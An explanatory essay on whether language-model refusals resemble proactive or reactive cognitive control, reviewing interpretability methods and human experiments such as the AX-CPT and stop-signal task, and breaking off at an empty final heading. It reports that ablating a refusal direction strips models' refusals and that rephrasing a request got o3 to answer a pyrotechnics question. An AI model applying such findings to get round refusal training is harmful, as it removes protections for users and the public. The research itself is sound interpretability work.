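# Proactive and reactive control as a lens on how language models refuse

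## How a language model produces a refusal

A refusal is a response in which a language model does not do what the user asked, usually because the request looks harmful. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse some requests. The user sees only the result, typically a sentence beginning "I'm sorry", which the model could have reached in two ways. It may never have formed an answer (early non-generation), or it may have prepared one, and perhaps begun to write it, before overturning it (late override). Cognitive neuroscientists make a similar distinction in people, between control set up in advance (proactive) and control called up when a problem appears (reactive). Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have seldom described refusal in those terms, but many of their experiments are relevant to the distinction.

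### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run through all the model's layers is called a forward pass, so a refusal of forty tokens takes forty passes. The loop doesn't store a separate draft of the whole answer, so any preparation the model does before writing must be in its activations, the numbers the network computes to predict each token.

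In a chat, the sequence starts with the prompt, which consists of any developer instructions followed by the user's request. Next come a few chat-template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and then the response. Because the template tokens are the same for every request, any difference in the activations at those positions must come from the text before them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) measured activations at these positions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to see how a model formulates its response.

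According to Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, an ordinary chat model has to settle whether to refuse by the end of the chat template, because the first token it writes already belongs to the reply ("Sorry" or "Sure"). But that token may not settle the matter, since a model can write "Sure" and then refuse a sentence later. Most leading systems are now reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (intermediate working) between the template and the final response, so the decision could come at any point in that chain.

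### Layers, and why the past stays fixed

Within a forward pass, every token position has its own vector, the residual stream. In Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that vector has 4,096 numbers and goes through 32 layers. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer then adds to it twice. Leaving out some normalisation steps, for position i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

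new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the "unembedding" matrix to get a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

Since every layer only adds, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and researchers can examine what each component added. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, that a later layer may cancel a strong signal from an earlier one. An override could take this form, with one layer adding a signal towards an answer and a later layer adding the opposite.

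A mask limits attention at each position to that position and the ones before it, so the activations at the fifth word of a request depend only on the first five words. Software can therefore store the keys and values of earlier positions (the vectors through which later positions look them up) in a key-value cache, and compute only the new position at each new token instead of repeating the earlier work.

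Nothing the model writes later can change the activations it computed while reading the request. If those activations carry no trace of the request's harmfulness, a later harm signal cannot add one to them and has to be computed from what the cache holds. If an answer began to form while the model was reading, a late override cannot erase it from those positions. Either the override has to outweigh the partial answer at later positions, or attention at those later positions must not pick it up.

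Some recent models, called looped transformers, pass the vectors through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications in all, according to a September 2026 article by Raschka. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops part of its architecture too, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), although Raschka notes that OpenAI had not confirmed this. In a looped model, depth means the number of layer applications so far. The rule about the past still holds because each application keeps its own cache entries.

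### What developers train, and what counts as refusing

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) note in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, has no trained refusal mechanism. Developers add one by fine-tuning the model on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

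For years the usual target was binary, comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how brittle that can be: OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic material in full, and flatly refused a blunter request for the same information. Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to pick among a direct answer, high-level guidance that stays within the safety policy, and a refusal that comes with a reason and some alternatives. In the reinforcement stage the reward is a product,

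reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. To take invented numbers, a detailed harmful answer might score 0.9 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The last of these wins.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the safe completion rate as its primary metric on difficult prompts, and it also measures needless refusals. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, so information from outside the request can change whether the model refuses it.

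None of this shows how the model produces the refusal. The reward in Yuan and colleagues' scheme depends only on the prompt and the final response, so a model that never formed the harmful answer would receive the same reward as one that formed it and held it back.

A reply can announce a refusal and then comply anyway, so counting refusals requires checking what the reply delivers. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the replies this way. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, partially in 4%, and not at all in 77%. In the remaining 2%, a separate filter, not the model, blocked the request before any reply came back. Anthropic likewise runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 that block some benign requests as a precaution, and studying the model's activations would not explain those blocks.

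Of the replies that did not comply, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason, while few cited policy or inability. In 39%, the model also gave other substantive content, such as safer information on the same topic. It is harder to say whether the model formed an answer in these cases, because it clearly prepared one, though not the one the user wanted.

Older open models behave more simply. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reason in 77% of its refusals, often using much the same words each time. Interpretability researchers rely heavily on open models because they need access to a model's internals, and their scoring often assumes stock phrasing. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and had a second model check for harmful content because phrase-matching cannot detect it. Much of the evidence is therefore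 about short, formulaic refusals, and it is uncertain how far it applies to the longer, redirected replies of current systems.

A model may also refuse because it does not know the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) covers questions that the accompanying image cannot answer, and separately counts refusals based on missing evidence. It also flags mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt at an answer. Refusals due to missing knowledge can be hard to distinguish from refusals due to offensive content. Shrivastava and Holtzman asked models for figures such as a country's average IQ, which a model might refuse to give because the question is offensive or because it lacks a good number. An experimenter who pools such cases may be averaging over two mechanisms.

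### Tools for looking inside

The simplest way to find out how a model represents harmful requests is to compare averages. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at one layer and one token position, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4). Two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference-in-means direction is then r = (4, 3). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). A new request with activation (3, 4) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 along that direction, which is closer to the average harmful score (6.4) than to the average harmless score (1.4).

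Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 training requests of each kind, at every layer and every template position after the request. But subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful set and answer the harmless one, so r could reflect recognition of harm, the coming refusal, or both.

A linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from, say, a thousand requests and labels each request 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The researcher then fits a weight for every number in the activation so that the weighted sum comes close to the label, and tests the weights on new requests. A probe that does well shows that the activations contain information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the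 field, stresses this limit.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of a middle layer, which gives the token the model would predict if it stopped there. *CBMAS* (2026) traces the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the lens might give "Sure" after layer 18 and "Sorry" after layer 30 at the last template token, which would resemble a late override. But training fits only the last layer's output to the unembedding matrix, so a reading from a much earlier layer can be misleading, and a missing "Sure" would not prove that no answer was under way.

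Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers. For a request about forging a passport, the activation might be 7 times a feature for official documents plus 4 times a feature for deception, plus a remainder that the dictionary doesn't capture but that may still matter. People choose these labels after reading the texts that activate each feature strongly.

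Unlike these methods, activation patching changes the model's computation by copying an activation from one run into another. The standard example, which Zhang and colleagues take from 2022 work by Meng and others, uses the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The researchers first scrambled the embeddings of "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle", and then restored the original activations piece by piece. If restoring an activation brought "Seattle" back, that activation carried the needed information. They found the fact in early feed-forward layers at the words "Space Needle", and later attention layers carried it to the final token. In a study of refusal, one could copy an activation from a harmful request into the run for a harmless one and see whether the model now refuses. The method requires a separate forward pass for every activation tested.

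Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, or removes it, while the model runs. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes it as pushing activations in a chosen direction to induce a desired behaviour. In the two-number example, adding r = (4, 3) to the harmless activation (2, 0) gives (6, 3), the activation of one of the harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues added such a direction in Gemma 7B, a small Google model, and asked it for three benefits of yoga. It refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing a direction is more like a lesion in neurology, and in the same study it made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Steering can push activations to values that no ordinary request would produce, so it is good evidence of what a direction can cause but weaker evidence of what the direction does without steering.

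## Proactive and reactive control in people

Patching and steering can show which activations a refusal depends on, but they can't show whether to call the refusal early or late without definitions of those terms. Psychologists have been working on such definitions since at least 2007, when Todd Braver and two colleagues described the dual mechanisms of control framework in a book chapter. *The variable nature of cognitive control* (Braver, 2012) restated the framework and reviewed the evidence. Cognitive control is the ability to regulate thoughts and actions to fit one's goals, and Braver proposes that people have two ways of doing it.

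In proactive control, a person keeps a goal or rule active before a demanding event, so that it biases attention and action in advance. In reactive control, the person calls up the goal only when an event or conflict triggers it. Braver calls these "early selection" and "late correction".

Braver illustrates the distinction with the Stroop task, in which people see colour words printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. When the word "red" appears in green ink, the prepotent response (the one a person would make by default, without control) is to say "red". Someone using proactive control keeps the goal of naming the ink colour in mind between words, so there is less conflict when "red" appears. Someone using reactive control lets the goal lapse until the clash between word and ink brings it back, so the correct answer comes more slowly. If the word and ink agree, there is no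 clash and the goal may never come back, but the answer is correct either way. Braver does not claim that people hold these goals in words or are aware of them.

### When the brain should be active

Braver's predictions for the brain are mostly about timing. Proactive control should produce sustained activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, starting before the demanding event. Reactive control should produce a brief burst there after the event, along with activity in a wider network. That network could include the anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflict, or memory regions that retrieve the goal by association. A familiar object or situation can therefore bring a goal back, even without conflict.

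He also predicts that the prefrontal cortex can hold a goal over time only if it gets a short dopamine signal when the cue appears, and that without this signal it can respond only briefly.

Braver expects many prefrontal regions to show either pattern, depending on the task. If that is right, we can learn little about whether control was proactive or reactive just from seeing that a region is active during a controlled response. We also need to know when the activity began relative to the event.

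Both modes have drawbacks. Braver's example is a person who means to buy groceries after work. With proactive control, the person keeps the intention in mind all afternoon, and so turns down a late meeting and takes the road to the shop. But holding the intention takes up working memory that other tasks could use, and makes the person less responsive to unexpected, potentially important things. Proactive control also needs a reliable cue ahead of time, so that the person knows what to prepare for. With reactive control, the person forgets about shopping until seeing the list on the car seat reminds them. This leaves working memory free for other tasks during the afternoon, but the person may agree to the late meeting before seeing the list, or fail to notice the list and drive straight home.

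Braver concedes that a single mode would make for a simpler theory, but he argues for two because of these trade-offs. He thinks people mostly use a mixture. The two systems may be at least partly independent, so both could run at once, although in 2012 he still listed that as unconfirmed. He also wanted computational models of how people shift between modes, because without them it is tempting to imagine a little person in the head who notices that control is needed.

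### Expecting to be misled

One way to test the framework is to change how often interference occurs and see whether brain activity occurs earlier. Burgess and Braver (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms of Interference Control in Working Memory*, did this with 19 people in an MRI scanner. On each trial, participants saw five words for 2.5 seconds, waited 5 seconds, and saw a probe word. They had to say whether the probe was one of the five.

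On the hard trials, the probe was absent from the current list but had been in the previous one. Such a word feels familiar, which tempts people to answer "yes". Participants took 1,109 milliseconds on average to reject these words, compared with 890 for words that had not appeared recently, and their error rate was about 12 percentage points higher.

These misleading probes made up 10% of trials in some blocks and 40% in others. In both kinds of block, half of all probes came from the previous list. The blocks differed in whether familiarity usually pointed to the right answer or the wrong one.

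Averaged over eleven regions, activity during the wait was 0.90% above the resting level when misleading probes were common and 0.55% above it when they were rare. Participants could not yet know whether the coming probe would mislead, so this activity cannot have been a reaction to it. The pattern reversed after the probe. When misleading probes were rare, six regions responded more strongly to them than to new words, but only one did when they were common.

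The evidence that early activity was higher in the 40% blocks is stronger than the evidence that late activity faded. Burgess and Braver picked the eleven regions because their activity during the wait was higher in those blocks, which makes the gap look larger than it would in regions chosen some other way. Still, they searched for regions with the opposite pattern and found none. The drop from six regions to one is weaker evidence because it only counts regions that passed a statistical threshold. When the researchers compared late responses in those regions directly between the two kinds of block, they found no significant difference. People may have added proactive control without giving up much reactive control, which Braver's framework allows.

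There are other reasons for caution. Some of the activity during the wait could come from people memorising the list more thoroughly. The frequency of misleading probes had no significant effect on speed or accuracy, so the brain data show a change in timing but not that it improved performance. No lateral prefrontal region clearly switched from one pattern to the other, and only the pre-supplementary motor area, towards the midline of the frontal lobes, showed both. Braver cites other experiments in which the same lateral prefrontal region did shift, for instance in people with schizophrenia whom researchers had trained to prepare. He leaves open how much the two modes share.

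### A task where preparing can hurt

If a group does better at a hard task, the reason could be proactive control or greater effort. The AX-CPT, a version of the older Continuous Performance Test, distinguishes the two by including a kind of trial on which preparing makes people do worse. It needs only letters and two possible answers, so it would be easy to adapt for a language model.

Participants see a cue letter, wait a few seconds, then see a probe letter. They press a "target" button if the cue was A and the probe is X, and a "non-target" button for every other pair. In the names of the trial types, B stands for any cue except A, and Y for any probe except X.

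| Trial type | Cue | Probe | Correct button | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | A | X | target | 40% |
| AY | A | not X | non-target | 10% |
| BX | not A | X | non-target | 10% |
| BY | not A | not X | non-target | 40% |

With these proportions, X follows 80% of A cues, and A precedes 80% of X probes, so either letter alone is a strong hint to press "target".

Someone using proactive control uses the cue to prepare a response. After an A they get ready to press "target", which is right on AX trials and wrong on AY trials, where they have to undo the preparation. After any other cue they get ready to press "non-target", so they feel little pull towards "target" when an X appears on a BX trial. Someone using reactive control does little with the cue until the probe arrives. On a BX trial the X then triggers the prepotent "target" response, and they must remember the cue in time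 to resist it. AY trials give them less trouble, because they haven't prepared to press "target" and nothing about the probe suggests it.

So proactive control should raise errors on AY trials and lower them on BX trials, while trying harder should lower both. Researchers combine the two error rates into an index:

index = (AY − BX) / (AY + BX)

The proactive behavioral index runs from −1, when all the errors are on BX trials, to +1, when they are all on AY trials. A positive value suggests proactive control and a negative one reactive control. Researchers also calculate the index from reaction times.

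Gonthier, Macnamara and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Proactive Control Shifts in the AX-CPT*, tried to shift healthy students toward proactive control and toward reactive control. In their first experiment, 76 students did the task and came back 4 to 14 days later for strategy training. The trainers told them that X usually follows A, asked them to prepare the likely response during the wait, and gave them 60 practice trials. Afterwards the AY error rate rose from 0.136 to 0.208, as expected if people were preparing more. The BX error rate, which more preparation should have lowered, barely changed, going from 0.045 to 0.044.

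The BX error rate had hardly any room to fall. Each student had 20 BX trials in the first session, so a rate of 0.045 is an average of less than one error per student. Reaction times could still improve, and responses got 36 milliseconds faster on BX trials but only 17 milliseconds faster on AY trials.

The index needs some care here. Putting the average error rates from the first session into the formula gives

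(0.136 − 0.045) / (0.136 + 0.045) = 0.50

but Gonthier and colleagues report a mean of 0.376. Most of the gap comes from a correction. About half the students made no BX errors at all in that session, and for a student with no errors of either kind the formula would be zero divided by zero. The researchers therefore replaced each error rate with (errors + 0.5) / (trials + 1). For a student with one AY error and no BX errors, this changes the index from 1 to 0.5. Applied to the group averages, it turns 0.136 into 0.153 and 0.045 into 0.067, and the index drops from 0.50 to 0.39.

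The small remainder arises because the researchers calculated an index for each student and then averaged the indices. Suppose one student makes 6 AY errors and 2 BX errors, and another makes 1 of each. Without the correction, their indices are 0.5 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. Pooling their errors gives 7 AY and 3 BX errors and an index of 0.4, because pooling gives more weight to the student who makes more errors. Both methods are valid, but their results are not interchangeable. The mean reported after training, 0.503, matches the pooled figure from before training only by coincidence.

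To discourage people from preparing a response, the researchers added no-go trials, in which the probe was a digit and people were supposed to press nothing. These trials were equally likely after an A and after any other cue, so the cue no longer determined what to do, and preparing a response could cause an error. The second experiment compared the standard task with this version in 92 students. The third gave the strategy training to 33 students who were already doing the no-go version.

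| Comparison | AY error rate | BX error rate | Mean index from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: before and after training | 0.136 → 0.208 | 0.045 → 0.044 | 0.376 → 0.503 |
| Experiment 2: without and with no-go trials | 0.100 → 0.078 | 0.058 → 0.201 | 0.113 → −0.279 |
| Experiment 3: no-go version, before and after training | 0.081 → 0.278 | 0.203 → 0.133 | −0.293 → 0.219 |

No-go trials more than tripled BX errors and turned the index negative. AY errors fell in that experiment, but the change was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, where BX errors were frequent enough to fall, training produced the full pattern of more AY errors and fewer BX errors. Training also made people more likely to press a button wrongly when a digit appeared. These errors rose from 10% to 25% of no-go trials after an A, and from 18% to 37% after other cues.

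These small changes to a task have large effects, in the directions the framework predicts. But the effects don't show whether people trade one mode for the other. Gonthier and colleagues point out that if the modes are separate, no-go trials may have weakened proactive control without strengthening reactive control. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the index alone, because better reactive control should mean fewer BX errors, with slower responses on those trials, and fewer BX errors raise the index, just as proactive control does. The separate AY and BX error rates are more informative than the index.

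### Stopping a response already under way

On a no-go trial, the instruction to hold back arrives with the probe, but in the stop-signal task it arrives later, when the person is already preparing to respond. Participants might press left or right to match an arrow as fast as they can. On a minority of trials, a second signal, such as a cross replacing the arrow, means they should not press. The time between the arrow and the stop signal is called the stop-signal delay.

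A successful stop leaves nothing to time, so researchers use a model to work out how long stopping takes. In the independent race model, the arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first decides what happens. A response escapes if

go time < stop-signal delay + stopping time

If a person's stopping time is 220 milliseconds and the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes 420 milliseconds after the arrow, too late to prevent any response faster than that. If the signal comes 300 milliseconds after the arrow, the person can't stop any response faster than 520 milliseconds. They fail more often because the signal came later, even though their stopping time hasn't changed.

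Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, explain how to run this reasoning backwards. The program lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, often in steps of 50 milliseconds, until the person fails about half the time. Suppose someone does 200 ordinary go trials and fails to stop on 45% of stop trials. If the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal follows, the responses that escape should be the fastest 45%. The finishing line is then the 90th fastest of the 200 go times, since 0.45 × 200 = 90. If that time is 420 milliseconds and the average delay was 200, the estimated stopping time is

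420 − 200 = 220 milliseconds

*Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* (van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie, 2022) reports that healthy young adults typically take 175 to 250 milliseconds to stop a response after a stop signal.

The estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If people fail to stop mainly when they respond quickly, their responses on failed stop trials should be faster on average than those on trials without a stop signal. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating a stopping time when they are slower. The estimate is also less reliable when participants delay responding to see whether a stop signal will come, so the guide recommends using stop signals on only a quarter of trials and telling people not to wait.

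Sometimes the stop process never starts. Researchers know this because some people respond even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, which should give them plenty of time to stop. The usual calculation ignores these lapses and therefore overestimates stopping time, so a person who stops quickly but occasionally misses the signal can appear to stop slowly.

Even without lapses, the estimate covers more than suppression. In *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) argue that it also includes detecting the signal and selecting the stop response, both of which must happen before anything can halt the action. They warn against confusing a task with a mechanism, as researchers do when they treat a stop-signal score as a direct measure of "inhibition".

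People also prepare to stop. Psychologists call this proactive inhibition, and many studies have measured it simply as slower responding when a stop signal might come. Elchlepp, Lavric and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive inhibitory control*, argue that it is broader and involves biasing both attention and response settings in advance. In their task, participants saw a string of letters or symbols and pressed a key for its colour when it turned yellow or green. The string also indicated what to do if it later turned bold: ignore the change, withhold the response, or make an extra response.

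The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and focused on trials where nothing turned bold. Any difference between the conditions had to come from preparation, because there was nothing to stop on those trials. They concluded that preparing to stop changes how people detect stimuli and select responses, and that it overlaps with other kinds of preparation, including some that involve no stopping.

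### Two meanings of "reactive"

The stop-signal task and the AX-CPT both separate early control from late control, but they measure lateness from different points. In Braver's framework, control is reactive if the person calls up the goal after the demanding event begins. Van den Wildenberg and colleagues define reactive inhibition as stopping an action that is already under way.

For example, on a BX trial, a person who at first ignored the cue sees the X, remembers that the cue was not A, and presses "non-target". This is reactive control, because the probe triggered it. The person may have remembered the cue before starting to make the "target" response, or may already have been moving a finger. The error rate is the same in both cases if the person presses the right button. In the stop-signal task, there is much less doubt that a response had started, because the stop signal comes only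 after the arrow that prompts it.

Reactive control is therefore not the same as late override. A refusal triggered by a request is reactive in Braver's sense, but it may still be early non-generation if the trigger works before any compliant answer forms.

"Proactive" also means different things in the two tasks. In the AX-CPT, a well-prepared person facing a BX trial is already set to press the right button, so they may not need a late correction. In the stop-signal task, a prepared person still starts the go response and has to cancel it if the signal comes. Preparation usually makes them more likely to cancel it in time.

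### How well the distinction holds up

Evidence that an instruction shifts a whole group doesn't show that individuals have a lasting preference for one mode. Braver's framework suggested that both were true, and in 2012 Braver called a stable individual tendency a "tantalizing possibility". Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*. They used the Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control (DMCC) battery, which has four tasks: the AX-CPT, a Stroop task, a task-switching test and a memory test with misleading probes. Each task has a baseline version, one that encourages proactive control and one that encourages reactive control. The 128 people who finished the study completed the whole battery online over three weeks, then repeated it.

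The battery works fairly well at the group level. A companion paper by Tang and others confirmed 20 of 26 predictions about how the different versions would change behaviour.

Individual scores are much less stable. The retest reliability of the AX-CPT error index was 0.18 in the baseline version, 0.39 in the proactive version and 0.22 in the reactive version, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. The index was more consistent within a single round of testing, with reliabilities between 0.65 and 0.80 when the researchers randomly split each person's trials into halves and compared them. So the index reflects something about how a person is doing the task at the time, but is a poor predictor of how that person will do it three weeks later.

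Reliability is low partly because experimenters favour tasks on which nearly everyone shows the same effect. This makes the effect easier to demonstrate but leaves little difference between people to measure. Another reason may be statistical, since the usual methods reduce each person to an average and ignore how much their responses vary from trial to trial. When Snijder and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates that variation along with the averages, the mean retest reliability of the reaction-time differences in the four tasks rose from 0.39 to 0.85. They did not apply this model to the error index, so its reliability estimates remain low.

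A more serious problem, which better statistics did not fix, was that people's scores on different tasks were barely related. If people had a general tendency towards one mode, those who scored high on one task should tend to score high on the others. The researchers correlated the tasks in pairs within each version, using both the usual averages and the Bayesian estimates. Of the 36 correlations, 33 fell between −0.20 and 0.20, and the Bayesian ones averaged about zero. The reliabilities were too high for measurement noise to explain these weak correlations.

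The averages in the same data also support the concern about the index. The mean index was −0.18 at baseline and rose to 0.16 in the proactive version, as expected. In the version meant to encourage reactive control, it was −0.09, slightly higher than at baseline, although on a simple reading of the index it should have fallen. This is consistent with the idea that better reactive control prevents BX errors.

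The two modes therefore describe what people do under particular conditions better than they describe a trait that people carry from task to task. Comparing them with refusal requires only a description of behavior under particular conditions, not a single "control" score, and the human results give no reason to expect such a score to mean the same thing in two different tests.

The terminology is less clear than the experiments. Van den Wildenberg and colleagues found 570 papers with "proactive inhibition" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and argue that researchers use the term for at least two mechanisms. Their example is a driver approaching a traffic light that may change. The driver can keep the same speed but get ready to lift a foot off the accelerator, which makes the stopping response faster. Or the driver can slow down, which makes the car easier to stop but doesn't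 improve the driver's reactions. In the race model, the first strategy shortens the stopping time and the second lengthens the go time.

Slower responding and faster stopping do not always occur together. van den Wildenberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Zandbelt and others in which a cue gave the chance of a stop signal as 0%, 24% or 35%. People responded more slowly as the chance rose, but they did not stop any faster. In other experiments, people did stop faster when stop signals were more frequent. A report of "more proactive inhibition" could therefore refer to slower responding or faster stopping, and the reader has to check whether the researchers measured the go time or the stopping time.

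## What early and late could mean inside a language model

In the human experiments, events all follow a single order in time, from cue to probe to response. A language model's computation has two orderings, one through the layers within each forward pass (depth) and one from token to token along the text (token position). The same event can be early in one ordering and late in the other, and training comes before both.

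### Depth and token position

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe how the two orderings constrain each other. When a model computes layer ℓ at position t, the results it can use from earlier positions are

{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

Layer 12 at a new token can look up what layer 11 produced at any earlier token, but not what layer 20 produced there. This holds even while the model is writing, when every layer at the previous position has already finished, as *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) points out. Only the emitted token gets from the top of the network back to the bottom. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits, while the final vector it came from has thousands of numbers.

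Here, one computation is "earlier" than another if the second depends on the first. This ordering may differ from the order in which a computer does the work. Software usually processes a whole prompt in parallel, so it may compute layer 1 at the last word before layer 2 at the first word. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) therefore counts the steps of execution as a third ordering, separate from layers and input positions.

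Mozer and colleagues illustrate this problem with a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then said the same bank very likely had an ATM. The researchers explain the error using work by Lepori and others on a smaller model, in which the "river bank" meaning emerged only in the deep layers. The shallow layers at later words had no access to that result, so they used the more common meaning. A similar problem arises with two-step questions. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites a finding by Biran and others that a model may complete the first step too deep in the network to have enough layers left for the second. Copying the result from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of these failures.

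The same constraint could affect refusal. Suppose that, in a 32-layer model, a harm signal first appears after layer 20 at the last word of a request. This is early by token position, because the model hasn't written anything yet. But at the next position, the first 20 layers can't use that signal. Unless they compute it again, they could start forming a compliant answer that the last 12 layers would have to override. If the signal had appeared after layer 8, the last 24 layers could have used it, and the compliant answer might not have started to form.

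A process can also happen late in the network's depth but at the very start of the response. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to reasoning models at the first token of the chain of thought. The deep layers moved words like "Okay" up the ranking and refusal words down, even when the model later refused, so this suppression did not settle the outcome.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives a reason to track both layer order and token order. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model raised the probability of refusal words for about two layers, but the effect faded before reaching the output. Adding the same direction again at every generated token restored much of the refusal, which tracking layers alone would not have shown.

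Proactive control requires a person to have a rule in mind, not just to know it, so a model's refusal is not proactive merely because training came first. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026), which models the AX-CPT mathematically, treats reactive control as a stimulus retrieving a stored response rule. By analogy, training stores the rule in the model's weights, and whether control is proactive or reactive depends on what brings the rule into the activations.

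### Trigger and preparation

Control can be reactive whether or not a wrong response was already under way when it began. Etzel, Brough and colleagues (2022) write in *The Dual Mechanisms of Cognitive Control dataset* that reactive control can start from conflict or from "conflict-associated event features". Conflict requires a rival response, but a feature that has only accompanied conflict in the past can trigger control without one.

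*A spatial version of the Stroop task* (Spinelli and Lupker, 2024) describes experiments in which some colour words usually appear in a clashing ink and others usually in a matching one, mixed in one list. People can't know which kind is coming, yet the clash slows them less on the words that usually clash. One explanation is that seeing such a word makes people attend more closely to the ink. This control is reactive because the word triggers it, but it could begin before the person has prepared the wrong answer.

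One thing to establish about a refusal is what triggered it, which could be context that came before the request, the request itself, or the model's own output. An experimenter can test a candidate by changing only that and checking whether the model still refuses.

The other is preparation, meaning whether a compliant answer had formed before control overturned it. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread paired 129 two-choice questions with statements of harmful intent, and tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the correct answer internally while withholding it. But a model might represent the answer just because it has understood the question, which is knowledge rather than preparation. The answer counts as prepared only if the model would have given it had control not intervened. Preparing an opening word is also different from preparing an answer, since a model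 can have "Sure" ready without having worked out anything to put after it.

### Is recognising harm reactive?

When a model recognises harm while reading a request, it does so before writing a word, which sounds proactive. By Braver's definition it is not:

1. Control is proactive only if the goal is active before the demanding event. If the event calls up the goal, control is reactive, and "by definition not dependent on advance contextual cues", as Braver puts it.
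2. For a model facing a harmful request, the demanding event is the request. Before it arrives there is nothing to refuse.
3. When the model refuses because it recognises harm in the request, the request's own features call up the refusal. The model would have answered a harmless request in the same context.
4. So the refusal is reactive, even if the model settled on it before the first word of the reply.

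Premise 1 is a definition and premise 3 describes the kind of refusal at issue, so the argument depends on premise 2. The best reply is that the demanding event is writing the response, and the request is only the cue for it. In the AX-CPT, people respond to the cue letter in the ordinary sense, but psychologists still call their control proactive because they use the letter to prepare for the probe. *Proactive Control in Bilingual Language Switching* (Lončarek and Kubota, 2026) lists detecting a cue and decoding its meaning among the components of proactive control. In the study, 39 Croatian-German children named pictures in whichever language a flag indicated. They were faster when the flag appeared half a second before the picture than when the two appeared together. On this view, a harmful request corresponds to the flag, the template tokens to the half-second wait, and the start of the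 response to the picture.

The reply is weak because the picture gives the children new information (the thing they have to name), whereas only the template, which is the same every time, comes between a request and a response. A plainly harmful request presents the task and the reason to refuse it at once, which is more like showing the flag and picture together, the condition in which the children could not prepare. The reply works better when the harm comes first. If a user states a harmful purpose and then, three sentences later, asks a question that would be innocent by itself, the purpose is a cue to the question.

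Recognising harm in a single plain request is therefore reactive by Braver's definition, but only if timing is measured from the request. Someone who measures from the first word of the response can call the same process proactive and still agree about what happens inside the model. Naming what triggers the process is more informative than calling it proactive or reactive.

### Four accounts of a refusal

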